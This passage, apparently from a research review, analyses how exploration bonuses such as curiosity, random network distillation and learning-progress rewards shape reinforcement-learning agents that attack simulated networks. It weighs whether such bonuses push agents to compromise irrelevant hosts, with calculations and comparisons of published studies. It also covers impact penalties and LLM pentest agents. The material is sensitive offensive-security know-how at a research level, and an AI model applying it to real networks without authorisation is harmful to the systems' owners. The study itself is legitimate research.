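After enough training, scanning the machine earns no curiosity bonus, but exploiting it still does. If an exploit succeeds with probability $p$, the forward model's best prediction for the compromised entry is $p$ itself. Its squared error is $(1-p)^2$ after a success and $p^2$ after a failure, so on average it is

$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p)$$

Even when a model predicts the correct probability that an exploit will succeed, its expected squared error is 0.25 for an exploit that works half the time and 0.16 for one that works 80% of the time. More training can't reduce this error.

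Researchers call this the *noisy-TV problem*, after a thought experiment in which an agent with a curiosity bonus finds a television showing static. No model can predict the next picture, so the agent can earn a bonus for as long as it watches. Burda and colleagues put a television in their nine-room maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. Agents learned far more slowly, whether their features came from an inverse model or a fixed random encoder, although some reached the goal consistently after much longer training.

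Because the agent causes this kind of noise, the inverse model doesn't filter it out. A picture that has just changed shows that the agent pressed the button, so the encoder keeps it. The encoder keeps a host's access entries for the same reason, since they show that the agent ran an exploit. *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability* (2018) reports a similar problem in a 3D maze, where the agent could fire a weapon and its own shots disrupted the curiosity module.

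Even a small amount of randomness can distract an agent that has a curiosity bonus. Burda and colleagues, in their work on random network distillation, also tested a bonus based on predicting the next observation. They used Atari games that sometimes repeated the agent's last action instead of carrying out the new one. On Montezuma's Revenge, the agent kept moving back and forth between two rooms, because no model could predict whether its next step would cross the boundary. It scored 400 on average, far below the agent with no bonus.

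The lasting bonus for an exploit depends on whether it succeeds. The table gives the squared error on the compromised entry alone, after the forward model has learned the true success rate.

| Success rate of the exploit | Bonus after a success | Bonus after a failure | Average per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.16 |

When an exploit is reliable, a failed attempt earns a bonus 16 times as large as a successful one. So in the long run this bonus rewards attempts on irrelevant hosts, and it rewards compromising them only to the extent that attempts succeed.

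Unlike a noisy television, an exploit stops producing a bonus once it succeeds, because the forward model can predict that the host will stay compromised. The agent needs $1/p$ attempts on average to compromise a host, so the lasting bonus from one host comes to $\frac{1}{p} \times p(1-p) = 1-p$ per episode. That is 0.5 for the machine in the example and 0.2 for one with an 80% exploit. The host starts the next episode uncompromised, so the agent can collect the same bonus again. Although a prediction-error bonus depends on all of training, this part of it resets each episode, like the episodic bonuses described earlier.

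The scale $\eta$ determines whether that makes an attack worthwhile. On the example machine, success changes two entries, so the average error per attempt is 0.5. Each attempt subtracts 1 from the reward, and the bonus outweighs this only if $\eta$ is above 4. Another exploit in the same network subtracts 3, works 80% of the time and gives only user access, which changes one entry, so $\eta$ would have to be above 37.5. These thresholds apply to raw entries, and an encoder would change them by making the errors larger or smaller. They also exclude any later gains from the agent's new position.

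Scans can also become noisy televisions if the agent trains on many generated networks, because the forward model can't predict which services a host runs until the agent has scanned it. Suppose each of five services runs on a fifth of hosts, independently of the others. The average error of the best prediction is then $5 \times 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.8$, more than three times the error on a single entry from a 50% exploit. NASim's generator makes host configurations resemble one another, which would lower this figure. The agent does learn something useful from such a scan, but the bonus is just as large when the host is irrelevant.

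### Why random network distillation reacts differently

The target network has one fixed output for each observation. An exploit's success and failure lead to different observations, and the predictor can learn the output for both. The calculation does not include uncertainty about which one will occur. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) describes the experiments with agent-controlled televisions as the motivation for this design.

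Random network distillation can still fail if noise keeps producing observations that the agent has never seen. In *Curiosity-Critic*, Bhaskara and Wang (2026) tested this on a grid of 900 cells. Each cell in one half always shows the same 200-bit pattern, while each cell in the other half shows 200 new random bits on every visit. After 35,000 steps, they measured a model's error on the predictable half. The error was 7.11 with a plain prediction-error bonus and 6.84 with random network distillation applied to the patterns. Applying random network distillation to the agent's position instead gave an error of 2.22, slightly better than the 2.35 for an agent that moved at random.

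The outcome of an exploit in a simulator is more like a single coin flip than 200, so its noise should add less to this bonus over time. Random outcomes on many hosts produce many combinations, but a predictor that generalises between them will have low error on most of them. Time stamps or random text in the observation would be more like Bhaskara and Wang's patterns, and could defeat this bonus as they defeat an episodic count.

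The gain from switching methods is less clear in *Prioritized Generative Replay* (2024), which used a noisy maze. An agent with no bonus scored 7.3, one with the curiosity module scored 5.6, and one with random network distillation scored 8.2. The spread within each group was about 2 points, so these differences may be due to chance.

A bonus for unfamiliar observations can also keep an agent returning to states that are rare because they are difficult to reach. Burda and colleagues noticed that once their agents had collected all the game rewards they could reliably get, the agents often settled into risky behaviour, such as jumping back and forth over a moving skull. This may be because dangerous states are hard to reach, so the predictor has been trained on few examples of them. On a network, hosts that are hard to compromise would be the equivalent. An exploit that works one time in five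 gives the predictor a quarter as many examples of success per attempt as one that works four times in five, so the bonus for that success should last longer.

### Rewarding progress instead of error

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed curiosity bonuses in 1991. That same year, he suggested that an agent could earn a reward when its model improves instead of when the model is wrong. The agent should then get no reward for unpredictable events, because they don't improve its model.

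Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, turned this idea into a method called learning-progress monitoring. It trains a forward model in the usual way, along with a second network that estimates how large the forward model's error was before its latest update. The bonus is the difference:

$$r^i_t = g(o_t, a_t) - \varepsilon_t$$

Here $\varepsilon_t$ is the logarithm of the forward model's current mean squared error, and $g(o_t,a_t)$ is the second network's estimate of the earlier value of that logarithm for observation $o_t$ and action $a_t$. If an update cuts the error on a scan from 0.25 to 0.05, the bonus is $\ln 5$, or about 1.6. If an exploit works 50% of the time and the model has already learned that rate, the error is 0.25 before and after the update, so the bonus is zero. If the exploit instead works 80% of the time, single attempts give positive or negative bonuses that average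 to zero.

Hou and colleagues compared several bonuses on a task where a car must get out of a valley. In the noisy version, the agent had an extra action that froze the car and replaced the observation with random numbers. The table shows how much of the space of positions and speeds the agents visited, averaged over five runs.

| Bonus | Coverage without noise | Coverage with noise |
|---|---|---|
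| Curiosity with inverse-model features | 90.9% | 12.8% |
| Random network distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Disagreement among several forward models | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Learning-progress monitoring | 76.5% | 67.0% |

Noise reduced coverage the least for learning-progress monitoring, though two of the other methods covered more without noise. Its lead over the disagreement method in the noisy version is small compared with the variation of about 15 points between its own runs. In a 3D maze with 2,176 places to visit, it reached 1,340 when one action triggered random images, more than any other method tested. It had the highest score in four of six Atari comparisons. In Space Invaders, noise lowered its score by 3.9% and reduced the score of the method that had done best without noise to zero.

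Bhaskara and Wang solve the same problem by training a second model to estimate the error that will remain after learning ends, then subtracting that estimate from the current error. On their grid, this gave an error of 1.86, close to the 1.74 they got when they supplied the true amount of noise. A simpler bonus, based on how much a single update reduces the error on the latest observation, gave 2.94, worse than moving at random. This is consistent with Hou and colleagues' argument that a progress bonus should start from the average earlier error because a single measurement is too noisy.

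Neither group tested a network. The noise in their experiments replaced or filled the whole observation, while an unreliable exploit affects only a few entries. The principle should still carry over, and an agent with a progress bonus would have no lasting reason to repeat exploits just to see their random outcomes. It would still earn a bonus while the model learned which services run on an irrelevant host and how often each exploit works there.

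An agent that trains on many generated networks would have the opposite problem. Once its model accurately estimates how common each service is across networks, scanning a new host no longer improves the model, so on average the scan earns no progress bonus. The bonus rewards learning how networks behave in general, but the agent also needs the scan results to plan an attack on this particular network.

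### Paying for impact, and charging for it

Raileanu and Rocktäschel (2020), in *RIDE*, reward the agent for changing its surroundings. They train an encoder as in the curiosity module, but the bonus ignores the forward model's prediction and measures how far the features moved:

$$r^i_t = \frac{\left\lVert \phi(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_t) \right\rVert_2}{\sqrt{N_{ep}(s_{t+1})}}$$

$N_{ep}$ is the number of times the agent has visited the new state in the current episode, and dividing by its square root discourages the agent from repeatedly switching something on and off. The method, "rewarding impact-driven exploration", solved hard maze tasks in which agents with other bonuses never earned a reward, even after more than 100 million frames of training.

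On the example machine, again with raw entries, a service scan changes one entry and earns 1. A successful exploit changes two and earns $\sqrt{2}$ (about 1.4). A failed exploit earns nothing, so reliable exploits earn more per attempt than unreliable ones. A scan that reveals four new hosts earns 2, so this bonus can favour finding machines over compromising them, depending on how the designer encodes the observation.

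The amounts also hardly change during training. A well-predicted compromise has as much impact in the last episode as in the first, so an agent could earn this bonus from the same irrelevant host indefinitely. Raileanu and Rocktäschel present the lasting bonus as an advantage, since it keeps guiding the agent after other bonuses have faded. In their mazes it usually is one. They measured the average bonus for each kind of action in a maze of seven rooms:

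| Bonus | Opening a door | Moving forward | Turning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact-driven | 0.0490 | 0.0181 | 0.0071 |
| Random network distillation | 0.0032 | 0.0026 | 0.0031 |
| Curiosity module | 0.0055 | 0.0056 | 0.0052 |

Opening a door has the greatest impact, and the agent has to open the doors in this maze to reach the goal, so each door is like a stepping stone in a network. An office network is more like a maze with dozens of doors into rooms that lead nowhere, and the same preference would send the agent through many of them. Raileanu and Rocktäschel acknowledge this difficulty and suggest that future methods should distinguish desirable impact from undesirable, so that agents act safely and avoid changes that don't help with the task.

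Researchers who study side effects, the unintended changes an agent makes while doing its job, start from the opposite premise. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, subtract a penalty for impact. Their method, *attainable utility preservation*, gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random, and checks how much each action changes its ability to achieve them compared with doing nothing:

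$$\text{penalty}(s,a) = \sum_i \left| Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing) \right|$$

$Q_i$ is the total discounted reward that the agent could get from auxiliary goal $i$ after the action, and $\varnothing$ is the action of doing nothing. The agent receives the task reward minus this penalty, which is first rescaled and multiplied by a weight $\lambda$. In small grid worlds, agents with the penalty reached their goals without side effects such as pushing a crate irreversibly into a corner, and five random auxiliary goals were enough. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) got similar results in larger worlds with one auxiliary goal.

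The penalty for compromising a host depends on whether the agent can undo the compromise. Suppose one auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step in which the host is compromised, another gives 1 for every step in which it isn't, the exploit always works, and the discount factor is 0.9. Compromising the host now instead of one step later raises the value of the first goal by 0.9. If the compromise is permanent, as it is within a NASim episode, it lowers the value of the second by 9. Nearly all of the penalty therefore comes from losing the option to keep the host uncompromised. If the agent could easily restore the host, the penalty would be much smaller.

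Because the formula uses an absolute value, it penalizes the agent for gains in ability as well as losses. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) introduced an earlier measure, relative reachability, that penalizes the agent only when states become harder to reach. Turner and colleagues count gains because an agent that becomes better at pursuing many goals may also become harder to correct. A penetration-testing agent gains such abilities with every machine it takes over, since each one can provide access to others.

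One method thus rewards a successful exploit on an irrelevant host, while the other penalizes it for much the same change in the network. But the penalty doesn't depend on the objective either, so it applies equally to stepping stones and targets, and the agent will attack them only if the task reward outweighs it. In Turner and colleagues' grid worlds, where reaching the goal earned a reward of 1, agents stopped finishing the task once $\lambda$ rose above 1.

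## Whether the bonuses speed learning on large networks

An ablation, an experiment that removes one component and leaves everything else the same, can directly test whether exploration bonuses speed learning. Researchers would train an agent with and without the bonus on networks of increasing size, repeat each run several times, and compare how much training each version needs. Apart from a 2025 ablation on a power network, most of the evidence for attack agents comes from studies that changed several components at once. Some of these agents did much better than the agents they were compared with, but it is unclear how much the bonus contributed.

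### Five changes to one algorithm

A deep Q-network is a neural network that takes the state as input and estimates how much reward the agent can expect after taking each possible action. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate and occasionally picks one at random. Zhou and colleagues made five changes to this algorithm in *Autonomous Penetration Testing Based on Improved Deep Q-Network*.

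| Change | What it does |
|---|---|
| Curiosity module | Adds a bonus for states that the agent predicted badly |
| Noisy network | Adds random noise to the neural network's weights, so that the agent's choices vary |
| Soft Q-learning | Gives every action some chance of selection, with better chances for higher estimates |
| Prioritised replay | Trains more often on past steps where the estimate was most wrong |
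| Duelling network | Estimates how good the state is separately from how much better one action is than another |

The noisy network and soft Q-learning also make the agent try a wider range of actions. Even if better exploration explains the agent's success, that exploration could come from either of these instead of curiosity.

Zhou and colleagues also built a second version that chooses the host and the operation separately. The original has one output for each pair of host and operation, or 204 on the example network of 17 hosts with 12 operations each. The second version has one output for each host and one for each operation, or 29 in total. On a network of 150 hosts with 18 operations each, the number falls from 2,700 to 168.

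The table shows roughly how many episodes each agent needed before its performance levelled off near the best achievable.

| Agent | 17 hosts, with honeypot | 80 hosts | 100 or 120 hosts | 150 hosts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain deep Q-network | Did not converge | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Five changes | 1,000 | Converged | Struggled to converge | Struggled to converge |
| Five changes, separate choices | 600 | 200 | 300 | 400 |

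The middle column has two sizes because the paper's table of scenarios gives 100 hosts and its text gives 120. The correct number is probably 100. The table lists 17, 21 and 31 subnets for the three generated networks, which fits one subnet for every five hosts, plus one, if the networks have 80, 100 and 150 hosts. By that rule, a network of 120 hosts would have 25 subnets.

On the example network, the five changes together clearly helped. On the larger networks, both agents had the curiosity module, so curiosity can't explain why one kept learning and the other struggled. The only difference Zhou and colleagues describe is that the agent that kept learning chose the host and the operation separately. Without that separation, curiosity and the other four changes were not enough on networks of 100 or more hosts. They did not train an agent with separate choices and no curiosity, so it is unknown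 whether one would have done just as well.

Separating the choice of host from the choice of operation lets the agent learn more from each step, because every attempt improves its estimates for both. With 150 hosts and 18 operations, an agent that chooses them jointly has tried each pair about four times after 10,000 random steps. An agent that chooses them separately has tried each host about 67 times and each operation about 556 times. Separation doesn't improve an untrained agent's odds, since random choices still produce any particular pair once in 2,700 steps on average. It also makes the agent choose the operation without regard to the host it has just picked. If two hosts look promising and need different exploits, it will sometimes try the wrong exploit on each.

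Both agents also learned faster on a network of 80 hosts than on one of 17. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the honeypot, which only the smaller network contains. If the larger networks kept the generator's default rewards, those may also have helped, and the experiment would then be a poor test of learning from rare rewards.

### An agent that avoids repeating itself

*Behaviour-Diverse Automatic Penetration Testing* (Yang and Liu, 2022) used random network distillation instead of the curiosity module. Its agent, CLAP, learns by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which adjusts the probabilities of the agent's actions directly and keeps each adjustment small.

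CLAP also has a *coverage mask*, which makes it less likely to choose actions that it has already taken. The program counts how often the agent has taken each action in the current episode, and a small neural network decides from the current state how much weight to give those counts. Training also includes a penalty for repetition:

$$L^{\text{coverage}} = \sum_i \min(a_i, c_i)$$

If $a_i$ is the probability that the agent takes action $i$ next and $c_i$ is the number of times it has already taken that action, each action already tried adds its full probability to the sum, and untried actions add nothing. The penalty therefore equals the probability that the next action repeats an earlier one. An agent that puts 30% of its probability on actions it has already tried incurs a penalty of 0.3.

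CLAP's mask has much the same effect as an episodic count of operations on hosts. It steers the agent towards untried actions whether or not they lead to a target, so CLAP might explore almost as widely without random network distillation. The mask's penalty also discourages the agent from retrying a failed exploit, even though retrying is usually sensible when an exploit is unreliable, for example if it works 80% of the time.

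Yang and Liu compared CLAP with a plain deep Q-network, Zhou and colleagues' agent, and a hierarchical deep Q-network on NASim networks of 8, 16 and 23 hosts. All four learned the 8-host network. On 16 hosts, the plain deep Q-network failed and Zhou and colleagues' agent became unstable. The agents based on deep Q-networks generally converged faster than CLAP, but CLAP was steadier, especially on larger networks.

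The slower convergence is weak evidence against the bonus. PPO normally discards its experience after each update, while a deep Q-network stores past steps and trains on them repeatedly. PPO therefore often needs more experience for reasons unrelated to exploration. CLAP's steadiness could also come from PPO, which limits how much the policy can change at once. Yang and Liu did not train CLAP without its bonus.

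The rival agent's instability is harder to reconcile with the earlier results. Zhou and colleagues reported that both their versions learned a similar network of 17 hosts, made harder by a honeypot, and that the version with separate choices learned networks of up to 150 hosts. The agent with a curiosity bonus therefore seems to have succeeded in Zhou and colleagues' tests but struggled in Yang and Liu's, possibly because the settings differed or because of how Yang and Liu rebuilt it.

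Yang and Liu also tested CLAP on a modified version of CAGE, a simulator from a 2021 competition. Actions in CAGE can involve both a source and a target host, so the number of actions grows roughly with the square of the number of hosts. They also made each action available only when its preconditions were met. A hierarchical agent quickly settled on a mediocre strategy, while CLAP kept improving. Yang and Liu attribute this to CLAP's coverage mask, but the test compares two entirely different agents, so it can't isolate the mask's effect.

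*Behaviour-diverse automatic penetration testing* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the journal version published three years after the preprint, moved the emphasis away from curiosity, changing "curiosity-driven" in the subtitle to "coverage-based". In the abstract, Yang, Chen and colleagues credit the coverage mechanism with managing the large number of actions and do not mention random network distillation. They report that CLAP reduced attack operations by nearly 35% compared with leading methods and could handle up to 500 hosts. A press release, Frontiers Journals' *New AI Model Enhances Automated Cybersecurity Testing for Large-Scale Networks* (2025), lists the competing methods as HDSPI-DQN, HA-DQN and DUSC-DQN. The first is probably a misprint for NDSPI-DQN, Zhou and colleagues' agent.

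The 35% figure measures the length of an attack, not the amount of training. An agent could learn slowly and still end up with a short attack. The abstract also claims better training efficiency but gives no figure for it.

### Speed against footholds

Yang and Liu ran one experiment directly relevant to how many hosts an agent attacks. A tester may want to reach the target quickly or gain access to as much of the network as possible, a choice that Yang and Liu call the dilemma of "depth vs breadth". They gave the agent two separate rewards in CAGE, one for compromising target hosts, minus a small penalty for each action, and another for each time it gained administrator access to a host.

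The usual way to combine two rewards is a weighted sum, which can miss good compromises. Suppose three policies have these scores, where 1 is the best possible:

| Policy | Speed to the target | Footholds gained |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1 | 0 |
| Thorough | 0 | 1 |
| Balanced | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The balanced policy scores 0.4 under any weights that add up to 1. One of the other two always scores at least 0.5, so a weighted sum never selects the balanced policy. Yang and Liu instead measured how far a policy falls short of the ideal on each objective, multiplied each shortfall by its weight, and took the larger result:

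$$\max_o \; w_o \left| V_o - z^*_o \right|$$

$V_o$ is the policy's value on objective $o$, $z^*_o$ is a value slightly above the best seen so far, and $w_o$ is the objective's weight. With equal weights and an ideal of 1 on both objectives, the direct and thorough policies fall short by 0.5 and the balanced policy by 0.3, so a designer who wants the smallest shortfall would choose the balanced one.

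They trained agents with many weights and plotted the number of actions each needed to compromise the target against the number of footholds it gained. Their method found agents that beat those from the weighted sum. The text gives no figures for either measure, so it is unclear how many additional actions an extra foothold requires.

Agents in this experiment received an explicit reward for every foothold, so that reward alone could explain how widely they spread. To measure the effect of the random network distillation bonus, researchers would have to set the foothold reward to zero and compare agents with and without the bonus.

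### Controlled comparisons in games and network defence

Video-game researchers had already found that bonuses could look better in individual demonstrations than in a broad comparison. In *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*, Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2020) tested several bonuses, including pseudo-counts, the curiosity module and random network distillation, with the same learning algorithm. The bonuses raised scores on Montezuma's Revenge, the game earlier studies had emphasised. On other games with rare rewards, they were not meaningfully better than occasionally taking a random action, and the methods that did best on Montezuma's Revenge often did worse on easier games.

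Bates, Mavroudis and Hicks (2023) made a similar comparison for agents that defend networks in *Reward Shaping for Happier Autonomous Cyber Security Agents*. They used the second CAGE challenge, in which a defender protects a small company network from a scripted attacker that starts on an employee's computer and tries to disrupt a critical server. The defender can inspect hosts, remove the attacker, restore a host or set up decoys. Its rewards are zero or negative. It loses up to 1 point for each compromised host, 1 for each restoration (which disrupts legitimate users) and 10 each time the attacker disrupts the server.

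Bates and colleagues retrained the agent that had won the challenge, with and without a curiosity module, running each version 15 times for 75,000 episodes. They tested both versions against two attackers. One has the network layout and goes almost straight to the server, and the other explores each subnet before moving on. The table gives average scores, with standard deviations in brackets. Scores closer to zero are better.

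| Attacker | Steps in the test | Without curiosity | With curiosity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the layout | 30 | −4.2 (2.2) | −4.5 (2.6) |
| Knows the layout | 100 | −16.0 (5.5) | −18.1 (10.0) |
| Explores | 30 | −5.6 (1.3) | −6.0 (1.5) |
| Explores | 100 | −17.0 (4.3) | −19.0 (7.8) |

Over 100 steps, curiosity made the average loss 12–13% larger and nearly doubled the spread. It also didn't speed up training. If the standard deviations describe differences between the 15 trained agents, gaps of about 2 points could be due to chance, so the safest conclusion is that curiosity brought no benefit.

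Curiosity had looked much better in an earlier defender that Mavroudis and Hicks helped build for the CAGE challenges, where a curiosity bonus improved scores "by nearly double" against the direct attacker. In the second challenge, their agent without curiosity scored about −10 at best, while two alternatives scored between −2 and −4. However, curiosity didn't help against the exploring attacker.

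Bates and colleagues offer several explanations for the change. The winning agent may already have learned every strategy that its observations and neural network allowed, so curiosity could not help it find more. It also chose decoys by a fixed rule, which reduced its need to explore. Finally, curiosity may have helped the earlier agents find unusual strategies that worked only because of simulator errors, which the organisers had since fixed.

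The bonus was small because the curiosity module's output had a scale of 0.01 and a weight of 0.1 in the total reward. Bates and colleagues saw no improvement with a scale of 1, but they tested it on a single agent for 30,000 steps. If each episode lasted 100 steps, that is 300 episodes, far fewer than in the main experiment.

In another experiment, they divided every penalty by ten, which in theory leaves the best policy unchanged. Against the direct attacker, learning was slower but the final score stayed the same. Against the exploring attacker, the score over 100 steps fell from −17.0 to −43.7. Training was therefore much more sensitive to this change in scale than to curiosity, and adding any bonus also changes the scale of the rewards.

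The result may not carry over to attackers. A defender tries to keep the network as it was, and many of its unfamiliar observations come from an attacker's progress. A curiosity bonus could therefore reward the defender for letting an attack continue. An attacker produces new states through its own actions and has to pass through some of them to reach a target, so it has more to gain from seeking them out.

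### Common pitfalls

McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 66 papers from 2018 to 2025 that applied deep reinforcement learning to security. They identified 11 common pitfalls and found an average of 5.8 per paper. They included the study by Bates and colleagues, who co-wrote the review, and the journal version of Yang and Liu's work. They left out the study by Zhou and colleagues and didn't publish results for individual papers. The table applies some of the review's criteria to the three main studies.

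| | 2021 attack agent (Zhou) | 2022 attack agent (Yang) | 2023 defence agents (Bates) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest network | 150 hosts | 23 hosts in NASim | 13 hosts |
| Comparison with and without the bonus | No | No | Yes |
| Training runs for each agent | Not stated | Not stated | 15 |
| Weight of the bonus | Not stated | Not stated | Stated |
| Learning curves | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The number of runs matters because reinforcement learning depends heavily on luck. One of two identical agents may happen to reach a target early and learn from it while the other does not. McFadden and colleagues recommend at least five runs, and 20 or more for stronger claims. Two-thirds of the papers they reviewed did not examine this variation adequately. If the figures of 600 and 1,000 episodes each come from a single run, some of the difference could be due to luck. Luck is less likely to explain the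 results on large networks, where the agent with separate choices converged at all three sizes.

Settings also affect performance. McFadden and colleagues trained defenders 20 times with each of four sets of settings, changing one setting at a time, and the final performance differed greatly. Zhou and colleagues used the same published settings for all three of their agents, but a learning rate that suits an agent with five changes may not suit a plain deep Q-network, so the plain agent's failure could partly reflect its settings. Their list of seven settings also omits the scale of the curiosity bonus, so readers can't tell how strongly the bonus influenced the agent.

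Half the papers in the review did not fully show that their gains came from what the agent had learned rather than from how the designers had set up the task. McFadden and colleagues recommend comparing the trained agent with one that acts at random. Neither study of attack agents reports this comparison. NASim's random agent usually reaches both targets on a 16-host network, so the useful measure at that size is how many fewer steps a trained agent needs.

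A bonus that speeds up training on one network may not make the agent any better on a network it has never seen. McFadden and colleagues trained defenders against a direct attacker. The defenders averaged −19.0 against that attacker but −104.1 against one that explored. Zhou and colleagues tested their agents on the networks where they trained, so their episode counts measure how quickly an agent learns a particular network.

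### How attack agents learn in 2026

Some recent attack agents use no novelty or curiosity bonuses. In *DYNAS*, Hassan, Islam and colleagues (2026) trained agents on simulated networks of more than 80 hosts with intrusion detection, unreliable scans and services that sometimes disappear. An agent receives a sensitive host's value the first time it gains root access there, minus penalties for its actions and for triggering the defences.

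Their agent is hierarchical. A manager picks one of eight subgoals, whose meanings it learns during training, and normally keeps it for several steps. A worker chooses individual actions to pursue that subgoal. Splitting a long attack into shorter stretches makes it easier to work out which decisions led to a reward. Training uses PPO with a small entropy term, which rewards the agent only for spreading its probability more evenly over actions. Unlike an exploration bonus, this term gives nothing extra for reaching a new host.

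Hassan and colleagues compared this agent with three simpler ones that had no manager. With the defences switched off, the simpler agents captured 32 to 37 of the 39 sensitive hosts on an 83-host network. So agents can learn large networks without an exploration bonus, at least with enough training. The full training schedule for the defended comparisons was about 20 million steps. But nearly half the hosts on this network are targets, so the agents find rewards far more often than they would in Zhou and colleagues' networks, where only two of 150 hosts are valuable.

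When all the defences were active from the start of training, the simpler agents captured only one or two sensitive hosts on average. Hassan and colleagues then tried a curriculum, which makes training harder in stages. The defences were off for the first 30% of training, mild for the next 30% and at full strength for the rest. The table shows how many sensitive hosts each agent captured on the same network with the defences at full strength.

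| Agent | Full defences from the start | Curriculum |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | 29.6 | 30.4 |
| Graph neural network | 1.0 | 28.5 |
| Invariant | 2.2 | 29.8 |
| Attention | 1.1 | 27.4 |

A curriculum deals with much the same problem as an exploration bonus, but it makes early success easier instead of adding a reward for unfamiliar states. These results don't show which approach is better, because none of the agents had a bonus.

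Agents built on language models also have the advantage of knowing something about computer security before reinforcement learning begins. In *Pentest-R1*, Kong, Hu and colleagues (2025) first trained a language model on more than 500 expert accounts of practice attacks. The model then practised on capture-the-flag exercises, in which it had to find hidden text called a flag. A model that has seen how experts proceed doesn't have to discover each step by chance.

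Kong and colleagues had the model practise using group relative policy optimisation, which generates several attempts at the same task and reinforces those that score above the group average. If every attempt fails and earns the same reward, the model has nothing to learn from. Small rewards for intermediate steps prevent this. The model earns 1 for capturing the flag and 0.1 for each valid command that runs successfully, and loses 0.1 for each command that fails.

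Neither of these systems uses a novelty or curiosity bonus, but two examples are too few to show that the field has abandoned such bonuses. Some designers still add something similar because rewards are rare. In 2026, Ondřej and colleagues added a fixed reward for every action that changes the state. *Pentest-R1* also rewards each successful command whether or not it helps, so ten successful commands that bring the model no closer to the flag earn as much as capturing it.

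## The argument that bonuses reward compromising irrelevant hosts

The claim that exploration bonuses systematically lead agents to compromise irrelevant hosts rests on four premises: an irrelevant host gives the agent new observations; the bonus for those observations doesn't depend on whether they help with the objective; the bonus outweighs the penalties and delay caused by the detour; and the agent learns during training to act on this incentive. The first two premises hold in most simulators. Whether the last two hold depends heavily on the numerical values involved.

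### New observations from worthless hosts

In the simulator that Simon, Libin and Mees built on NASim, only four properties of a host can change during an episode: whether the agent has discovered it, whether the agent can reach it, whether the agent has compromised it, and what access the agent has to it. None of these depends on the host's value. Compromising an office computer changes the same properties as compromising a target, so either gives the agent a new observation.

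One objection is that many hosts are alike, so the tenth office computer is hardly new. In Zhou and colleagues' table of hosts for their example network, the 13 worthless hosts have only eight different combinations of operating system, services and processes. If the bonus generalises across similar machines, it should fade on the duplicates after the agent has compromised one of each kind.

But one of the two targets has the same combination as four of the worthless hosts. A bonus that fades on those four will fade on the target too. Similarity between hosts therefore reduces the reward for compromising irrelevant hosts, but it can also remove the help the bonus was supposed to give.

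### Novelty and the objective

If the agent's observations leave out host values, its bonuses don't depend on which host is the target. Moving the value of 100 from that target to one of the four worthless hosts that match it would change the objective, but every visit count and prediction error would stay the same, and so would every bonus.

Some observations do include a host's value. In Simon, Libin and Mees's simulator, each host has an entry marking whether it is sensitive. Few hosts are marked sensitive, so a bonus for unfamiliar observations may be larger when the agent finds one. The increase would come from the mark's rarity, so an equally rare mark on a honeypot would have the same effect.

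A bonus can fail to reward information at all, let alone useful information. In the alarm example of Viteri and colleagues, an agent can either inspect a machine or play with its display. One reward they analyse is the surprise of each observation, $-\log_2 q$, where $q$ is the probability the agent gave that observation beforehand. At every discount factor between 0 and 1, all the policies that maximise this reward skip the inspection. By contrast, if the reward is the total information gained about the environment, a policy that explores strictly better always scores higher, provided there are finitely many possible environments and the reward is undiscounted. But such a reward still treats facts about an irrelevant host as no less valuable than facts about a target.

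The best defence of novelty bonuses is that an agent that hasn't found the targets has to look somewhere. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, treat count-based and prediction-error bonuses as rough signals of the *value of information*:

$$V_I(s,h) = V^*(s,h) - V^*(s,h_0)$$

Here $V^*$ is the total reward the best possible learner can expect from state $s$, $h$ is everything it has experienced so far, and $h_0$ is no experience. Searching an empty part of a maze has positive value because it leaves a smaller area to search, while watching a noisy television has none because what the agent sees can't help it get more reward. Lidayan and colleagues argue that bonuses that match this value poorly mislead agents.

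A bonus for compromising unfamiliar hosts can be reasonable early on. Suppose two of 17 hosts are worth 100 each and the agent can't tell which. Compromising a host at random then gains 11.8 on average, so if each attack carries a penalty of 4, searching is worthwhile even without a bonus. With two targets among 150 hosts, the average gain falls to 1.3, which is less than the penalty, although on a fixed network a target found once is also useful in every later episode. The bonus stops being reasonable when the agent returns to a host it has already compromised and found worthless. The agent has little left to learn there, but a bonus of $10/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of times it has compromised that host, still gives it 7.1 for the second compromise.

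In some tasks, pursuing novelty doesn't conflict with the objective. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) analyses one such task, in which the agent has to reproduce a dictated sequence. Getting more of the sequence right never reduces the total bonus, so any non-negative bonus based on the observations leaves the optimal policies unchanged. When the task reward is sparse, this also requires a high enough discount factor. A network whose hosts form a single line from the internet to the target would be similar, because every new host brings the agent closer to the target. However, the networks in this literature usually have many side branches.

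### What a detour costs

Suppose an agent can reach an off-objective host with a value of 0. A scan costs 1, and an exploit that always works then costs 3. The bonus for compromising the host is $10/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ counts compromises of this host over all of training, including the current one. With a discount factor of 0.9, the detour is worth

$$G(n) = -1 + 0.9\left(\frac{10}{\sqrt{n}} - 3\right)$$

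The first detour gains 5.3, the fifth gains 0.3, and the sixth loses slightly. An agent that hasn't found any target and has no better action available therefore gains from each of the first five detours.

Now suppose the agent knows how to reach a target worth 100, and that reward lies five steps ahead. The target currently counts as $100 \times 0.9^5 = 59.0$. The detour takes two steps, which reduces this to $100 \times 0.9^7 = 47.8$, a loss of 11.2. The first detour gains only 5.3, so the agent does better by going straight to the target. For the detour to pay, the bonus would have to exceed

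$$3 + \frac{1 + 11.2}{0.9} \approx 16.6$$

The result changes with the distance to the target and the discount factor.

| What the agent knows | Discount factor | Gain from the first detour | Loss from delay | Visits that pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
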